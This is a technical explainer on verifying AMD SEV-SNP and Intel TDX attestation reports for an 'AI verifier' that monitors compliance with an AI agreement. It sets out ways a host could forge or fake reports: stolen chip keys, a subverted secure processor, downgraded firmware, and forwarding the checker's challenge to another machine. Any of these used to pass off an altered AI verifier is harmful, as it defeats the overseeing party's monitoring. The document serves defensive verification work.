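# Forged enclave attestation: how signing keys and security firmware are compromised, and what a report is then worth

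## Attestation reports, the keys that sign them, and the AI verifier

Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance what software a computer is running. AMD and Intel build support for it into their server processors. The processor measures the software that starts in a protected part of the machine and records the result in a short signed file, the attestation report. Most people who rely on these reports today are cloud customers, who rent machines from a company and don't want to have to trust its staff. People who work on agreements about AI have also become interested, and they would need much more from a report than cloud customers do.

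Suppose two companies or governments have agreed to limit what each does with its AI systems. One of them, the host, has confidential records that would show whether it has kept to the limits, but it won't hand them over. The two therefore agree that an AI model, the AI verifier, will read the records and release only its finding. The host runs the model on its own machine, so the records never leave it. The other party, the checker, never sees the machine. It receives the finding and a signed report that the agreed model ran unmodified, and has to decide whether to accept the finding.

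Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the appeal of this arrangement. An outside auditor can request a report and review the code without seeing the private data, and companies already sell AI products that work this way because customers want the privacy. But under a treaty, the audited party physically holds the chips and may have the resources of a state.

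### What the processor protects and measures

On an ordinary server, nothing would stop the host from cheating. The host controls the hypervisor, the program that creates and runs virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine) and can read and change everything inside them. The host could swap the model, edit the finding, or run no model at all and type the finding by hand.

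A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data safe from whoever runs the machine. Intel's older technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects one program at a time in what Intel calls an enclave. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, so ordinary software can run there with little or no change. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX.

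*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD protects a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor. The memory controller encrypts data going from the processor to the memory modules, using a separate key for each virtual machine. The secure processor, a small extra processor on the same chip with its own firmware, generates those keys, and the hypervisor never gets them. Encryption alone would still let the hypervisor restore an old copy of some data or swap one piece of memory for another. So the hardware also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each 4-kilobyte page and at what address the page belongs, and it raises a fault when an access doesn't match. The host can still shut the virtual machine down.

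All this protects whatever software the host chose to start, honest or not. The launch measurement is there to identify that software. It is a cryptographic hash, a short fixed-length value that anyone can compute from a file. A change of one byte gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. As the host loads the first pages of a virtual machine, AMD's secure processor folds each page into a running value, using the hash function SHA-384:

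new value = SHA-384(old value, SHA-384 of the page's contents, address, page type, permissions)

Each step includes the previous step's result and the page's address, so the same pages in a different order or at different addresses give a different result. For a few pages, only the address is included, not the contents. One of these pages holds the secret keys that the virtual machine uses to communicate with the secure processor. Its contents differ at every launch, so including them would prevent the checker from working out the expected value beforehand.

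How much the launch measurement covers depends on how the virtual machine starts. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK*, a survey of cloud offerings, that AMD's measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, the first program a virtual machine runs, and not the operating system. Measured direct boot closes part of this gap. The hypervisor puts hashes of the operating system's kernel, initial files and start-up options in a table inside the firmware image, and the firmware checks each component against the table as it starts. Because the table is part of the firmware image, the launch measurement then covers these components too. Intel's design has one register for the state before launch and four that software can extend afterwards, so the kernel and start-up options normally have their own registers. AMD's SEV-SNP has no such runtime registers.

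Neither vendor's hardware measures files that the software reads from disk later. This matters to the AI verifier because a model's weights, the numbers that distinguish it from other models, are usually too large to be part of the launch image. A report covers the weights only if the measured software contains their hash and loads only weights that match it.

Large models also need graphics processors, which lie outside the confidential virtual machine. Nvidia's H100 has its own measurements and chain of keys, and software in the virtual machine can fetch the H100's report and pass it on with the CPU's. If the CPU's report is false, though, the checker has no reason to believe that this software handled the H100's report correctly.

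### AMD's signing chain

The report is about a kilobyte long. It contains the launch measurement, the firmware versions, usually a chip identifier, and 64 bytes chosen by the software in the virtual machine. The AI verifier could put a hash of its finding in those bytes, which would tie the finding to the report. Anyone can write a file with these contents, so the report's worth depends on its signature.

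A digital signature uses two related keys, one private and one public. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature from a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made from that file with the matching private key. If a single bit of the file changes, the check fails. The checker learns whose key it is from a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given owner. The certificate's issuer may need a certificate too, and so on up to a root key, whose public half the checker must already have.

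AMD's certificate chain starts with the AMD Root Key (ARK). AMD has a separate ARK for each product line, such as the Milan, Genoa and Turin generations of its server processors, and keeps the private halves in hardware security modules, devices built to use a key without releasing it. AMD uses the ARK to sign a certificate for an intermediate key, the AMD SEV Key (ASK), which it also holds. It then uses the ASK to sign a certificate for each chip's own key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The chip's secure processor derives the VCEK from the firmware version and from secrets that AMD fuses into the chip at manufacture, and signs the attestation report with it. By design, no software on the main processor can read those secrets.

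AMD must have kept each chip's secret or something derived from it. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), the company's key service generates each VCEK certificate when someone requests it. The request consists of a chip identifier and a set of firmware versions, which may be higher than any that AMD has released. The chip takes no part, so to certify a key that the chip has never used, AMD has to be able to compute that key itself.

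Cloud companies can instead use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes how it reaches a machine. AMD's key service holds secret seeds for each cloud company that enrols. It computes key material from them for a given firmware version, encrypts it so that only the intended chip can open it, and sends it to the company, which loads it into the machine. The encryption relies on the chip's own secret, which is further evidence that AMD has a copy of that secret. A separate intermediate key signs VLEK certificates, according to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023). Eisoldt and colleagues incorrectly say that the ASK signs them.

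VLEK certificates don't identify the chip. This matters to a checker who wants to know which machine the AI verifier ran on, especially since the host can restrict a virtual machine to the VLEK. Asad and colleagues regard the two keys as otherwise equivalent, and for a cloud customer they probably are.

### Intel's signing chain

Intel's chain has one more link, and its last steps run in enclaves on the main processor. When a confidential virtual machine requests a signed report, which Intel calls a quote, the TDX module (Intel's software for managing these virtual machines) first produces an unsigned report with an authentication code that can be checked only on the same machine. The quoting enclave, a small Intel program protected by SGX, checks the code and signs the report with its attestation key.

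The quoting enclave generates that attestation key itself, so Intel doesn't certify it directly. A second Intel program, the provisioning certification enclave, certifies it locally. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The quoting enclave produces a local report that contains a hash of its public key. The provisioning enclave checks this report, then signs it with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which it derives from the processor's built-in secrets and the state of the firmware. Intel holds a private intermediate key and a private root key. It signs a certificate for the PCK with the intermediate key, and a certificate for the intermediate key with the root key.

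Intel's copy of the secret is documented. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, a guide for users of the Sharemind software, describes a root provisioning key that is different in every processor and that Intel also knows, so that attestation can work. On the machine, only the provisioning enclave can derive the PCK from it. Servers that can take several processors have provisioning keys for the whole platform, and their owners have to register these servers with Intel. Intel states in the documentation of its registration service that it stores the platform keys and later derives the public halves of the PCKs from them.

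AMD's report-signing key belongs to a separate processor inside the chip, while on an Intel machine enclaves use both the attestation key and the PCK in memory that the main processor encrypts. An attacker would therefore target the AMD and Intel keys in different ways.

### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and firmware that must behave correctly for a report to be true. Vendors can repair most of it after sale.

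| Part | Platform | What it does | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Both | Runs first at power-on and loads the next stage | It doesn't; the code is part of the silicon |
| Microcode | Both | Translates instructions into the steps the silicon carries out | Vendor update, often with the machine's start-up firmware (BIOS) |
| Secure processor's bootloader and operating system | AMD | Start and run the secure processor | BIOS update |
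| SNP firmware | AMD | Launches and measures confidential virtual machines, signs reports | Vendor update, possible while virtual machines are running |
| SEAM loader and other Intel-signed start-up modules | Intel | Load the TDX module and guard the start-up process | Usually a BIOS update |
| TDX module | Intel | Manages and measures confidential virtual machines | New version from Intel |
| Quoting and provisioning enclaves | Intel | Sign reports and certify the attestation key | New version from Intel |

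Each updatable part of AMD's TCB has a security version number, a counter that AMD raises when it fixes a security flaw. On Milan and Genoa, the report lists four of them, for the microcode, the SNP firmware, and the secure processor's operating system and bootloader. Turin adds a fifth, for a component that AMD labels FMC. The boot ROM has no number because it never changes on a given chip. A flaw there lasts as long as the chip is in use, unless AMD can work around it in a later boot stage.

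Flaws in the updatable parts are routine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, a typical bulletin, describes a missing check in the secure processor's firmware. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could use the flaw to change how the machine routes certain traffic, and so possibly damage the integrity of a confidential virtual machine. AMD lists the fix separately for platform firmware, microcode and SEV firmware, along with the version value to look for in a report. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that operate TDX machines, describes a regular schedule for such fixes, with a target of two rounds a year. Fixes that arrive through the BIOS require a reboot.

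Besides firmware, Asad and colleagues' list of things to trust includes AMD's manufacturing, its custody of the root keys, and the restraint of whoever has physical possession of the machine. SEV-SNP isn't designed to withstand attacks that need physical access, such as fitting a memory interposer (a device between the processor and a memory module that watches or alters the traffic). They point out that the cloud operator SEV-SNP guards against is usually also the owner of the building, whom the customer has to trust. A cloud customer can accept that, since a large provider has a reputation to lose and little to gain from opening up its own servers. For the AI verifier, though, the party holding the machine is the one under suspicion.

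### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature on an attestation report shows only that someone or something computed it with the private key that matches the certificate. To conclude that the agreed model ran unmodified, the checker must also infer that only the chip had the key, that the firmware using the key measured the software accurately, and that the measured software is the agreed software and did not change after launch. Any of these can be false even when the signature is valid. AMD's firmware specification therefore overstates what a successful check shows when it says the check "proves" that the 64 bytes of free data came from the virtual machine the report describes. Asad and colleagues are more careful, but they also overstate it when they hold that a valid signature proves the report came from genuine AMD hardware.

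Asad and colleagues recount how researchers chained several firmware flaws on Milan processors and extracted the secret from which a chip's VCEKs derive. With it they could sign a report containing any launch measurement and any firmware version. AMD has since patched the flaws that gave them access, but a signature made with an affected chip's key doesn't show that the chip produced the report. A forged report passes the normal checks but is false about what ran or where. A dishonest host could use one to pass off an altered AI verifier as the agreed one, or to claim that the agreed verifier ran when none did.

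Someone other than the host could also forge reports. Gloria Z notes that anyone who has a chip's key, or who can get the vendor's certificate for a key of their own, can in principle produce valid reports for any software without possessing a chip. That includes AMD, Intel and any government able to compel them. This may not worry two companies settling a contract, but it would worry two states with a treaty, particularly if the vendor has its headquarters in one of them.

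## How to check a report, and four ways a false one can pass

Eisoldt and colleagues found that most current cloud services make customers rely on the cloud company to check reports, which defeats the purpose. With an AI verifier, the host would be in the cloud company's position, so the checker has to check the report itself or give the job to someone the host doesn't control.

Before any report exists, the checker needs its own copy of AMD's root public key, a list of the firmware versions it will accept, and the launch measurement that the agreed software should produce. According to Asad and colleagues, existing tools can compute that measurement from the virtual firmware, the operating system's kernel and initial files, the start-up options and the number of virtual processors. The host and the checker will get the same value only if every build of the software is identical byte for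 byte, since even a different timestamp inside one file changes the measurement.

### The procedure

The steps below are for an AMD report with a VCEK signature.

1. Send a fresh random value. The checker picks a random number that it has never used before and sends it to the AI verifier. The verifier hashes this number together with its finding and puts the result in the report's 64 free bytes, and the checker later recomputes the hash. A match rules out an old report that the host has kept and sent again, and it rules out a swapped finding. It doesn't show that the virtual machine started recently, only that the report is new.

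2. Obtain the certificates. The checker reads the processor model, chip identifier and firmware versions from the report and downloads the matching VCEK certificate from AMD's key service, along with the certificates for the ASK and ARK. It verifies the chain and compares the ARK with its own copy. Without that copy, as Asad and colleagues point out, someone who controls the network could substitute a false root key. The checker also confirms that the VCEK certificate contains the same chip identifier and versions as the report. This step rules out keys that the host made up.

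3. Check the certificates against AMD's revocation list. This rules out keys that AMD has declared invalid. It can't rule out a stolen key that AMD doesn't know about. The checker should get the list from AMD, since a host could pass on an outdated copy.

4. Verify the signature. The checker computes the SHA-384 hash of the report's first 672 bytes and tests the signature against it with the VCEK's public half. This rules out any change to the report after signing. AMD's firmware also has a setting with which the host can have the signature field filled with zeros, and the checker must treat such a report as worthless.

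5. Compare the launch measurement with the expected value. This rules out a modified AI verifier, provided that the modification was there at launch. The verifier will go on to read records that the host wrote, though. If one of them exploits a bug in the verifier before it requests its report, the measurement will still match.

6. Check the debug setting and the rest of the policy, a set of switches that the secure processor receives at launch and then holds fixed. The launch measurement doesn't cover the policy, so a virtual machine with debugging allowed has the same measurement as one without. With debugging allowed, the host can use firmware commands to decrypt the virtual machine's memory. The policy also controls whether a migration agent, a second virtual machine that helps move the first to other hardware, may take part. AMD counts the agent as part of the TCB and recommends checking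 its report too. For an AI verifier it is simpler to forbid one.

7. Check the firmware version against the minimum. This rules out firmware with flaws that AMD has already fixed, as long as the fix shows up in the report.

Checking an Intel quote takes the same steps but uses different files. The quote already contains the certificates for the attestation key and the PCK, and the checker compares several registers instead of one launch measurement.

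The checker also has to trust the program that does the checking, which reads files that a dishonest host may have designed to exploit a bug in it. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) object that existing checking services load separate code for each kind of processor into the same program, so a bug in the code for one endangers the results for all. They instead run this code in a sandbox and add a hash of it to the signed result, so that anyone relying on the result knows which code produced it. The sandbox added less than 3 milliseconds to the check of an AMD report when the program running the sandbox, rather than the code inside it, did the cryptography.

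### An AMD report field by field

AMD's firmware specification of January 2025 describes version 3 of the report. Asad and colleagues describe version 5, which adds two fields that record active fixes. The table follows version 5. "TCB" in a field's name means a set of security version numbers, one for each firmware component. Some fields come from the identity block, an optional signed file in which the software's owner states the expected measurement and policy. If the launch doesn't match them, the secure processor refuses to start the virtual machine.

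| Field | Who determines it | What the checker does with it |
|---|---|---|
| VERSION | Secure processor | Uses it to find the other fields |
| POLICY | Whoever requests the launch | Requires debugging off and no migration agent |
| GUEST_SVN, FAMILY_ID, IMAGE_ID | Software's owner, in the identity block | Treats them as labels |
| VMPL | Software that requests the report, within limits | Requires the privilege level at which the AI verifier runs |
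| CURRENT_TCB | Secure processor | Reads which versions are running now |
| COMMITTED_TCB | Host, by committing to an update | Reads the versions below which the host can't go back |
| REPORTED_TCB | Host, up to the installed versions | Matches it with the certificate and applies the minimum |
| LAUNCH_TCB | Secure processor | Applies the minimum to the versions at launch |
| Firmware major, minor and build numbers | Secure processor | Can require a particular build |
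| PLATFORM_INFO | Secure processor | Checks machine-wide settings, such as whether memory checks finished |
| LAUNCH_MIT_VECTOR | Secure processor | Checks which fixes were active at launch |
| CURRENT_MIT_VECTOR | Secure processor | Checks which fixes are active now |
| SIGNING_KEY | Host and software in the virtual machine | Learns whether to expect a VCEK signature, a VLEK signature or none |
| REPORT_DATA | Software in the virtual machine | Recomputes the hash of the random value and the finding |
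| MEASUREMENT | Secure processor | Compares it with the expected launch measurement |
| HOST_DATA | Host | Gives it no weight unless the measured software checks it |
| ID_KEY_DIGEST, AUTHOR_KEY_DIGEST | Software's owner, in the identity block | Can confirm who approved the launch |
| REPORT_ID | Secure processor | Recognises two reports from the same virtual machine |
| REPORT_ID_MA | Secure processor | Learns which migration agent took part, if any |
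| Processor family, model and stepping | Secure processor | Picks the right certificates and version layout |
| CHIP_ID | Secure processor; the host can blank it | Matches it with the certificate |
| SIGNATURE | Secure processor | Verifies it over everything above |

The VMPL field, which is easy to overlook, records the privilege level a report was requested for. Software in an AMD virtual machine can run at four levels, with 0 the most privileged, and a program can request reports only for its own level or less privileged ones. If the AI verifier runs at level 0, a less trusted program at another level of the same virtual machine can't obtain a level 0 report for its own finding. The host can also request a report about the virtual machine, but the secure processor then writes a special value in the VMPL field and zeros in REPORT_DATA, so a checker that reads both fields won't mistake it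 for a report from the verifier.

The report has four version fields because AMD lets the host update SNP firmware while virtual machines are running, and undo the update until the host commits it. Suppose the host starts the AI verifier on version 28, which has a known flaw, and then installs version 29. Until the host commits the update, CURRENT_TCB is 29 and the other three fields are 28. Afterwards, only LAUNCH_TCB is still 28. A checker that looked only at REPORTED_TCB would then see 29 and accept a virtual machine that the host could have attacked while it ran on the flawed version.

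Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* interprets LAUNCH_TCB as the lowest version on which the virtual machine ever ran, but the host could launch on version 29 without committing to it, then roll back to 28 and attack there. To prevent this, the checker can request a report as soon as the virtual machine starts and require COMMITTED_TCB to meet the minimum as well. It can then use REPORT_ID to confirm that the report accompanying the finding comes from the same virtual machine.

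### Fixes that version numbers don't show

A version number identifies the firmware a machine has loaded, but some fixes take effect only after a further step. This is why there are two mitigation vectors, in which each bit stands for one fix. Sampat (2026), in *[PATCH v5] crypto/ccp*, a Linux kernel change proposed by an AMD engineer, describes the step. The host queries the firmware for the fixes it supports, then requests them one at a time, and the firmware records those that succeed. If a bit is on in CURRENT_MIT_VECTOR and off in LAUNCH_MIT_VECTOR, the virtual machine started without the fix, and the checker cannot tell what the host did before applying it. *go sev guest*, a library for checking AMD reports, has a separate minimum for each vector.

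The meaning of a bit depends on the processor and the flaw, so the checker has to look it up in AMD's security bulletins. For the traffic-routing flaw that AMD announced in April 2026, it asks for SNP firmware version 29 or higher and mitigation bit 4 on Milan processors. It asks for at least version 28 on Genoa and version 5 on Turin, with no bit for either. AMD's bulletin *Stale Translation Lookaside Buffer (TLB) Entry Vulnerability* lists two forms of the fix, one in microcode and one in start-up firmware. Checking the minimum version of only one component could fail to recognize a machine that has the other fix. AMD also lists mitigation bits for this flaw.

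In some cases a report is of little help in telling whether a machine has a security fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that requires physical access and could run an attacker's code on the secure processor. The fix for Milan left the bootloader's version number unchanged, so a version check may not reveal that the fix is missing. AMD tells checkers to look at bit 5 of PLATFORM_INFO instead, but its January 2025 specification, published months before the fix, had already assigned that bit to the alias check, a start-up test for two memory addresses that lead to the same place. AMD doesn't explain how a checker could distinguish a machine with the newer fix from one with only the older alias check.

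A bulletin that AMD (2026) published in May describes another flaw, which could let an attacker with administrator rights run code on the secure processor without touching the hardware. On September 24 AMD removed all mitigation bits and version values from the bulletin, so it no longer lists anything in a report that would show the fix. For Genoa and Turin, the fix seems to have come in the same start-up firmware packages as the fix for the routing flaw. The routing flaw's version numbers may therefore be an indirect sign that both fixes are installed, but AMD doesn't promise this. Otherwise the checker has to ask the host, which it can't trust, which package it installed.

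### Four routes for a false report

Even a report that passes every step can be false, and there are four ways this can happen.

The first is a stolen signing key. Someone with the private half of a chip's VCEK can write any report and sign it on an ordinary computer, without running a virtual machine. They can fill in the agreed measurement, the random value they have just received, and a policy with debugging off. The chip identifier and reported version must still match the stolen key's certificate. If the key belongs to an old firmware version, the minimum-version check catches the forgery. If it belongs to the current version, no check on the report itself can detect the forgery, because the thief can make every field match.

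In the second route, the key stays safe in the chip, but the attacker gets it to sign a false report. They may run their own code on the secure processor, or leave its firmware intact and interfere with what it reads. In April 2026, ETH Zurich researchers disclosed an attack that could forge reports with software alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes another attack, which makes the secure processor read outdated data from memory. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that nobody can make the hardware sign false claims, so their system offers no protection against these attacks.

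The firmware fields help against the second route only where AMD has fixed the flaw, and even then some are better evidence than others. The VCEK depends on the firmware version, so an attacker who has taken over an old version of the SNP firmware shouldn't be able to sign as a newer one. The mitigation vectors and PLATFORM_INFO have no such link to the key. The firmware writes them into the report, so an attacker who controls the firmware can set them to whatever values will pass the check.

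The third route is to pass off outdated firmware, whose flaws are publicly known, as current. A dishonest host can't simply put a false version number in the report, because the signature would then fail against the certificate for the newer version. But if a fix didn't change the version number, the host can keep running the unfixed firmware. It can also launch the guest on old firmware and update before requesting the report, which works if the checker ignores LAUNCH_TCB. Finally, it might exploit a flaw in the update mechanism itself. AMD (2026) disclosed one in February that could let a privileged attacker downgrade firmware.

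In the fourth way, the report is genuine but comes from another machine. Suppose inspectors have examined one machine and connected it to the host's records. The host could forward the checker's random value to a second machine, where the agreed AI verifier is reading records the host has doctored. The second machine's report is correct about the software and the verifier's finding. The only sign of the switch is a different chip identifier, which VLEK certificates lack.

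The table shows which checks could catch each kind of false report. The check in the last row, a comparison with a list of known machines, is not part of the usual procedure.

| Check | Stolen key | Subverted or misled signer | Outdated firmware | Another machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random value | No | No | No | No; the host can forward it |
| Certificates and signature | No | No | Yes, if the report merely overstates the version | No |
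| Revocation list | Yes, once AMD has revoked the key | Only if AMD has revoked that chip's key | No | No |
| Launch measurement | No | No | No | No |
| Debug setting and policy | No | No | No | No |
| Firmware versions | Only if the key belongs to an old version | Yes, if the fix raised a version number | Yes, if the fix raised a version number and the checker reads LAUNCH_TCB | No |
| Mitigation vectors and PLATFORM_INFO | No | Yes, if the fix has a bit and the attacker doesn't control the firmware | Yes, if the fix has a bit | No |
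| Chip identifier against known machines | Only if the key comes from an unlisted chip | No | No | Yes, with a VCEK |

Most checkers today accept a report from any genuine AMD chip of a suitable model and version, so a current key stolen from any such chip, anywhere in the world, is enough to forge a report about a machine that doesn't exist. Accepting only chips on a known list would prevent this, but a host could still extract the key from a listed machine in its own building and forge reports with it.

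## How to set a minimum firmware version, and how patches restore trust

The last step of the procedure, comparing firmware versions with a minimum, works only if the checker picks the right minimum and raises it in time. Installing AMD's latest fix on every honest host doesn't protect the checker, because a dishonest host can keep the old firmware, and its reports will pass until the checker refuses that version.

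### The steps of TCB recovery

TCB recovery, which the vendor only partly controls, restores trust after a flaw by patching the firmware, issuing keys for the new version and rejecting the old version.

| Step | Who does it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Report the flaw | Whoever finds it, often academic researchers | The vendor learns of the flaw in private and asks the finder to stay silent until an agreed date |
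| Fix the firmware | Vendor | The vendor signs new firmware with a higher security version number |
| Distribute the fix | Vendor and server manufacturers | Manufacturers build the new firmware into BIOS updates for their machines |
| Install the fix | Host | The host updates, often with a reboot, and the processor derives a new key |
| Certify the new key | Vendor | AMD creates a VCEK certificate on request; Intel issues new PCK certificates |
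| Publish the flaw | Vendor | The vendor announces the flaw and the versions that contain the fix |
| Raise the minimum | Checker | The checker refuses reports from older versions |

Raising the minimum restores trust only in new reports. If the AI verifier ran on flawed firmware last year, its finding from then is still in doubt, because a host that knew of the flaw could have exploited it. The checker can ask for a second run on patched firmware, but it needs a way to confirm that the verifier is reading the same records.

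Recovery also depends on the new key, because the version number in a report can be trusted only if old firmware can't sign reports that carry the new version number.

### AMD's hash chain

AMD's first two versions of this technology, SEV and SEV-ES, had no such safeguard. Each chip signed reports with a Chip Endorsement Key (CEK) that never changed. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that an attacker could install an old, flawed version of the firmware, use the flaw to copy the CEK, and then sign reports that claimed any firmware version. AMD could fix the flaw in newer firmware, but that firmware still used the copied key.

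With SEV-SNP, AMD made the key depend on the version. The chip's fuses hold a 256-bit secret, the root seed. When the machine starts, the boot ROM passes this seed through a one-way hash function a certain number of times and gives the result to the next piece of firmware. Versions run from 0 to 255, and newer firmware receives a seed that the boot ROM has hashed fewer times:

seed for version v = root seed, hashed 255 − v times

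To see why this works, suppose a chain has only versions 0 to 5 and uses a toy hash function that squares a number and keeps the last two digits. If the root seed is 37, the next value is 69, because 37² = 1369, and the one after that is 61, because 69² = 4761.

| Firmware version | Times hashed | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 37 (the root seed) |
| 4 | 1 | 69 |
| 3 | 2 | 61 |
| 2 | 3 | 21 |
| 1 | 4 | 41 |
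| 0 | 5 | 81 |

Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in version 2 and copies its seed, 21. They can square it to get 41 and then 81, so they can also sign as versions 1 and 0. To sign as version 3, they would have to find a number whose square ends in 21. Four two-digit numbers fit (11, 39, 61 and 89), and with only a hundred possible seeds the attacker could try them all. With 256-bit seeds and a real hash function, nobody can work backwards. Once AMD releases version 3 with the flaw fixed, the chip receives 61 as its new seed, and the checker sets its minimum to 3 so that it rejects reports signed with the stolen seed.

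AMD deliberately made the calculation easy in the other direction. Version 4 receives 69 and can compute every older seed from it, so a host can update its firmware and keep reporting the older version until its customers are ready. But an attacker who breaks into the newest firmware gets the keys for every version so far, and only a newer version can shut them out. An attacker who gets 37 can sign as any version, including version 5, which AMD may not have written yet.

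Shen and Qin describe the real chain on Milan as having three layers, for the bootloader, the SNP firmware and the microcode. AMD's certificates also list a version for the secure processor's operating system. The boot ROM hashes the root seed a number of times that depends on the bootloader's version, then hashes the result once more, with zeros added before the input, to keep the layers' values separate. This gives the starting value for the SNP firmware's chain, which provides the starting value for the microcode's. The boot ROM also erases the intermediate values of its own chain and blocks further reads of the root seed until the machine next powers on, so later firmware shouldn't be able to see the seed.

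Because of this layering, the checker needs a minimum version for every component. Whoever controls an old bootloader has the starting value of the SNP firmware's chain and can therefore compute keys for every version of that firmware, including the newest. AMD's certificate for such a key would correctly list an old bootloader next to new SNP firmware. A checker that looked only at the SNP firmware's version would accept the certificate.

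Shen and Qin discuss a stricter design in which the key depends on the firmware's contents rather than its version number. Altered firmware would then get a different key even with a valid version number. But AMD couldn't release two builds under one version number, and hosts couldn't report an older version after an update.

### A worked example: the traffic-routing flaw

The Fabricked attack exploits the flaw in AMD's traffic routing mentioned in the previous section. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) say in *FABRICKED* that they told AMD about it in August 2025. AMD dates the first fix for a server processor to November 26, 2025, and it published the flaw as bulletin AMD-SB-3034 on April 14, 2026. Counting from August 3, the fix came after 115 days and the bulletin after 254.

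| Processor | Minimum in the report | AMD released the fix | Days after the report | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turin (EPYC 9005) | SNP firmware 5 | November 26, 2025 | 115 | 139 |
| Milan (EPYC 7003) | SNP firmware 29 and mitigation bit 4 | December 2, 2025 | 121 | 133 |
| Genoa and Siena (EPYC 9004 and 8004) | SNP firmware 28 | December 15, 2025 | 134 | 120 |

AMD prints these minimums in hexadecimal, so 29 appears as 0x1D and 28 as 0x1C. The dates are when AMD released the start-up firmware. AMD refers owners to their server's manufacturer for the BIOS update that contains it, so a host may have had to wait longer than the table suggests. The Turin date is uncertain, because AMD's bulletin on a different flaw lists November 10 for a package with the same version number. If that date is right, the first fix took 99 days.

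For the first 115 days, a checker had no way to know about the flaw, because there was no fix, new version number or announcement. An attacker who had found the flaw independently could have forged reports that passed every check. Even requiring the newest firmware would not have helped, because it had the flaw too.

Over the following 139 days, a checker could have seen SNP firmware version 5 in reports from updated Turin machines. A new version number is itself a sign that the old version has a problem, even if AMD hasn't said what it is, so the checker could have raised its minimum to 5 straight away. On Milan this wouldn't have been enough, because the minimum there includes a mitigation bit, and until April 14 a checker couldn't have known which bit to require.

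AMD's key service might give an earlier signal of an update. It issues certificates for unreleased versions so that customers have them ready, but AMD also lists an error for requests above the latest version. If the service does return that error, a checker could request the next version number daily to learn when AMD has registered it. AMD says it typically communicates these updates before releasing the firmware, so a host that buys AMD servers may hear of a fix earlier than a checker that doesn't.

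The bulletin is easy to misread because its description mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", which among AMD's main server processors means Turin, but its table of fixes also lists minimums for Milan and Genoa. When AMD published the flaw, it had no fix for the embedded version of Turin, only a target of April 2026, so no minimum version could yet make a report from one of those chips trustworthy.

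### Choosing the minimum

One bulletin gives minimums for one flaw. AMD-SB-3034 has none for the bootloader or the microcode, although other flaws may need them. So for each component, the checker should go through all of AMD's bulletins for that processor and take the highest value:

minimum for a component = the highest value that any bulletin requires for it

When a bulletin accepts either of two fixes, as with the memory-address flaw in the previous section, the checker's rule must accept either one too. The checker also needs a separate list for mitigation bits.

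The checker also has to decide how quickly to raise the minimum. Cloud customers usually allow some delay, because refusing every unpatched machine at once would shut down their own services. An AI verifier that inspects records every few months can wait for the host to update, so the checker can refuse all reports from the old version as soon as the new firmware is available. A host could then avoid inspection by never updating, so the agreement would need a deadline after which a missing update counts as a breach.

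### Intel's TCB levels

Intel's PCK also changes with the firmware version, but checkers don't have to collect minimums from bulletins because Intel publishes a signed list of TCB levels for each type of processor. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post by the moderator Scott_R_Intel on Intel's forum, defines a level as a set of components with their security version numbers. Each level also has a date and a status.

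The checker's software goes down the list from the newest level and stops at the first one whose minimum versions the machine meets for every component. Suppose the newest level requires microcode 13 and TDX module 5, and the machine has microcode 14 and module 4. The newer microcode doesn't make up for the older module, so the machine is assigned a lower level and gets that level's status.

Intel's *Platform TCB*, part of the documentation for its report-checking service, Trust Authority, explains the labels. The right-hand column below applies them to the AI verifier.

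| Status | Meaning | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has the latest patches and no known advisory applies | Accept |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The machine has the latest patches, but software in the TEE has to protect itself against some flaw | Accept if the measured software contains the protection |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The machine has the latest patches, but a hardware setting leaves a flaw open | Ask the host to change the setting |
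| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the previous problems apply | Ask for both remedies |
| OutOfDate | The machine lacks the latest patches | Refuse |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The machine lacks the latest patches and has an unsafe setting | Refuse |

A fully patched machine can fail to get Intel's best label. For several SGX flaws, Intel returns ConfigurationNeeded when hyper-threading, which lets two programs share one processor core, is on. SWHardeningNeeded is harder to resolve because Intel's data doesn't show whether the software in the enclave has the needed protection. The checker has to look for it in the AI verifier's source code, then use the measurement to confirm that this code ran.

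How a host installs a fix depends on the flaw. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, hosts can install some fixes while the machine is running, such as a new TDX module if the hypervisor supports it. Other fixes need a new BIOS. With some microcode fixes, a report shows the new version only if the microcode came from the BIOS.

In May 2025 Intel's list required a BIOS update for one flaw when an update made through the operating system should have been enough, as Scott_R_Intel admitted in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*. Some machines with an adequate fix therefore didn't get the best result. A more worrying bug in Intel's checking software, fixed in a late 2025 release, could leave out some of the advisories that applied to a machine's TDX module. The status and date were still correct. But Intel suggests, as one possible rule, refusing machines with particular advisories,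 and a checker that used only this rule could have accepted a machine it should have refused.

Intel also stops supporting old processors. After regular updates end, it may offer more for a fee. Later, it stops looking for flaws in the product. According to Intel, a machine of that type can't get UpToDate or any other positive result from the next recovery event onwards. This applies only to checkers that ask for the newest list.

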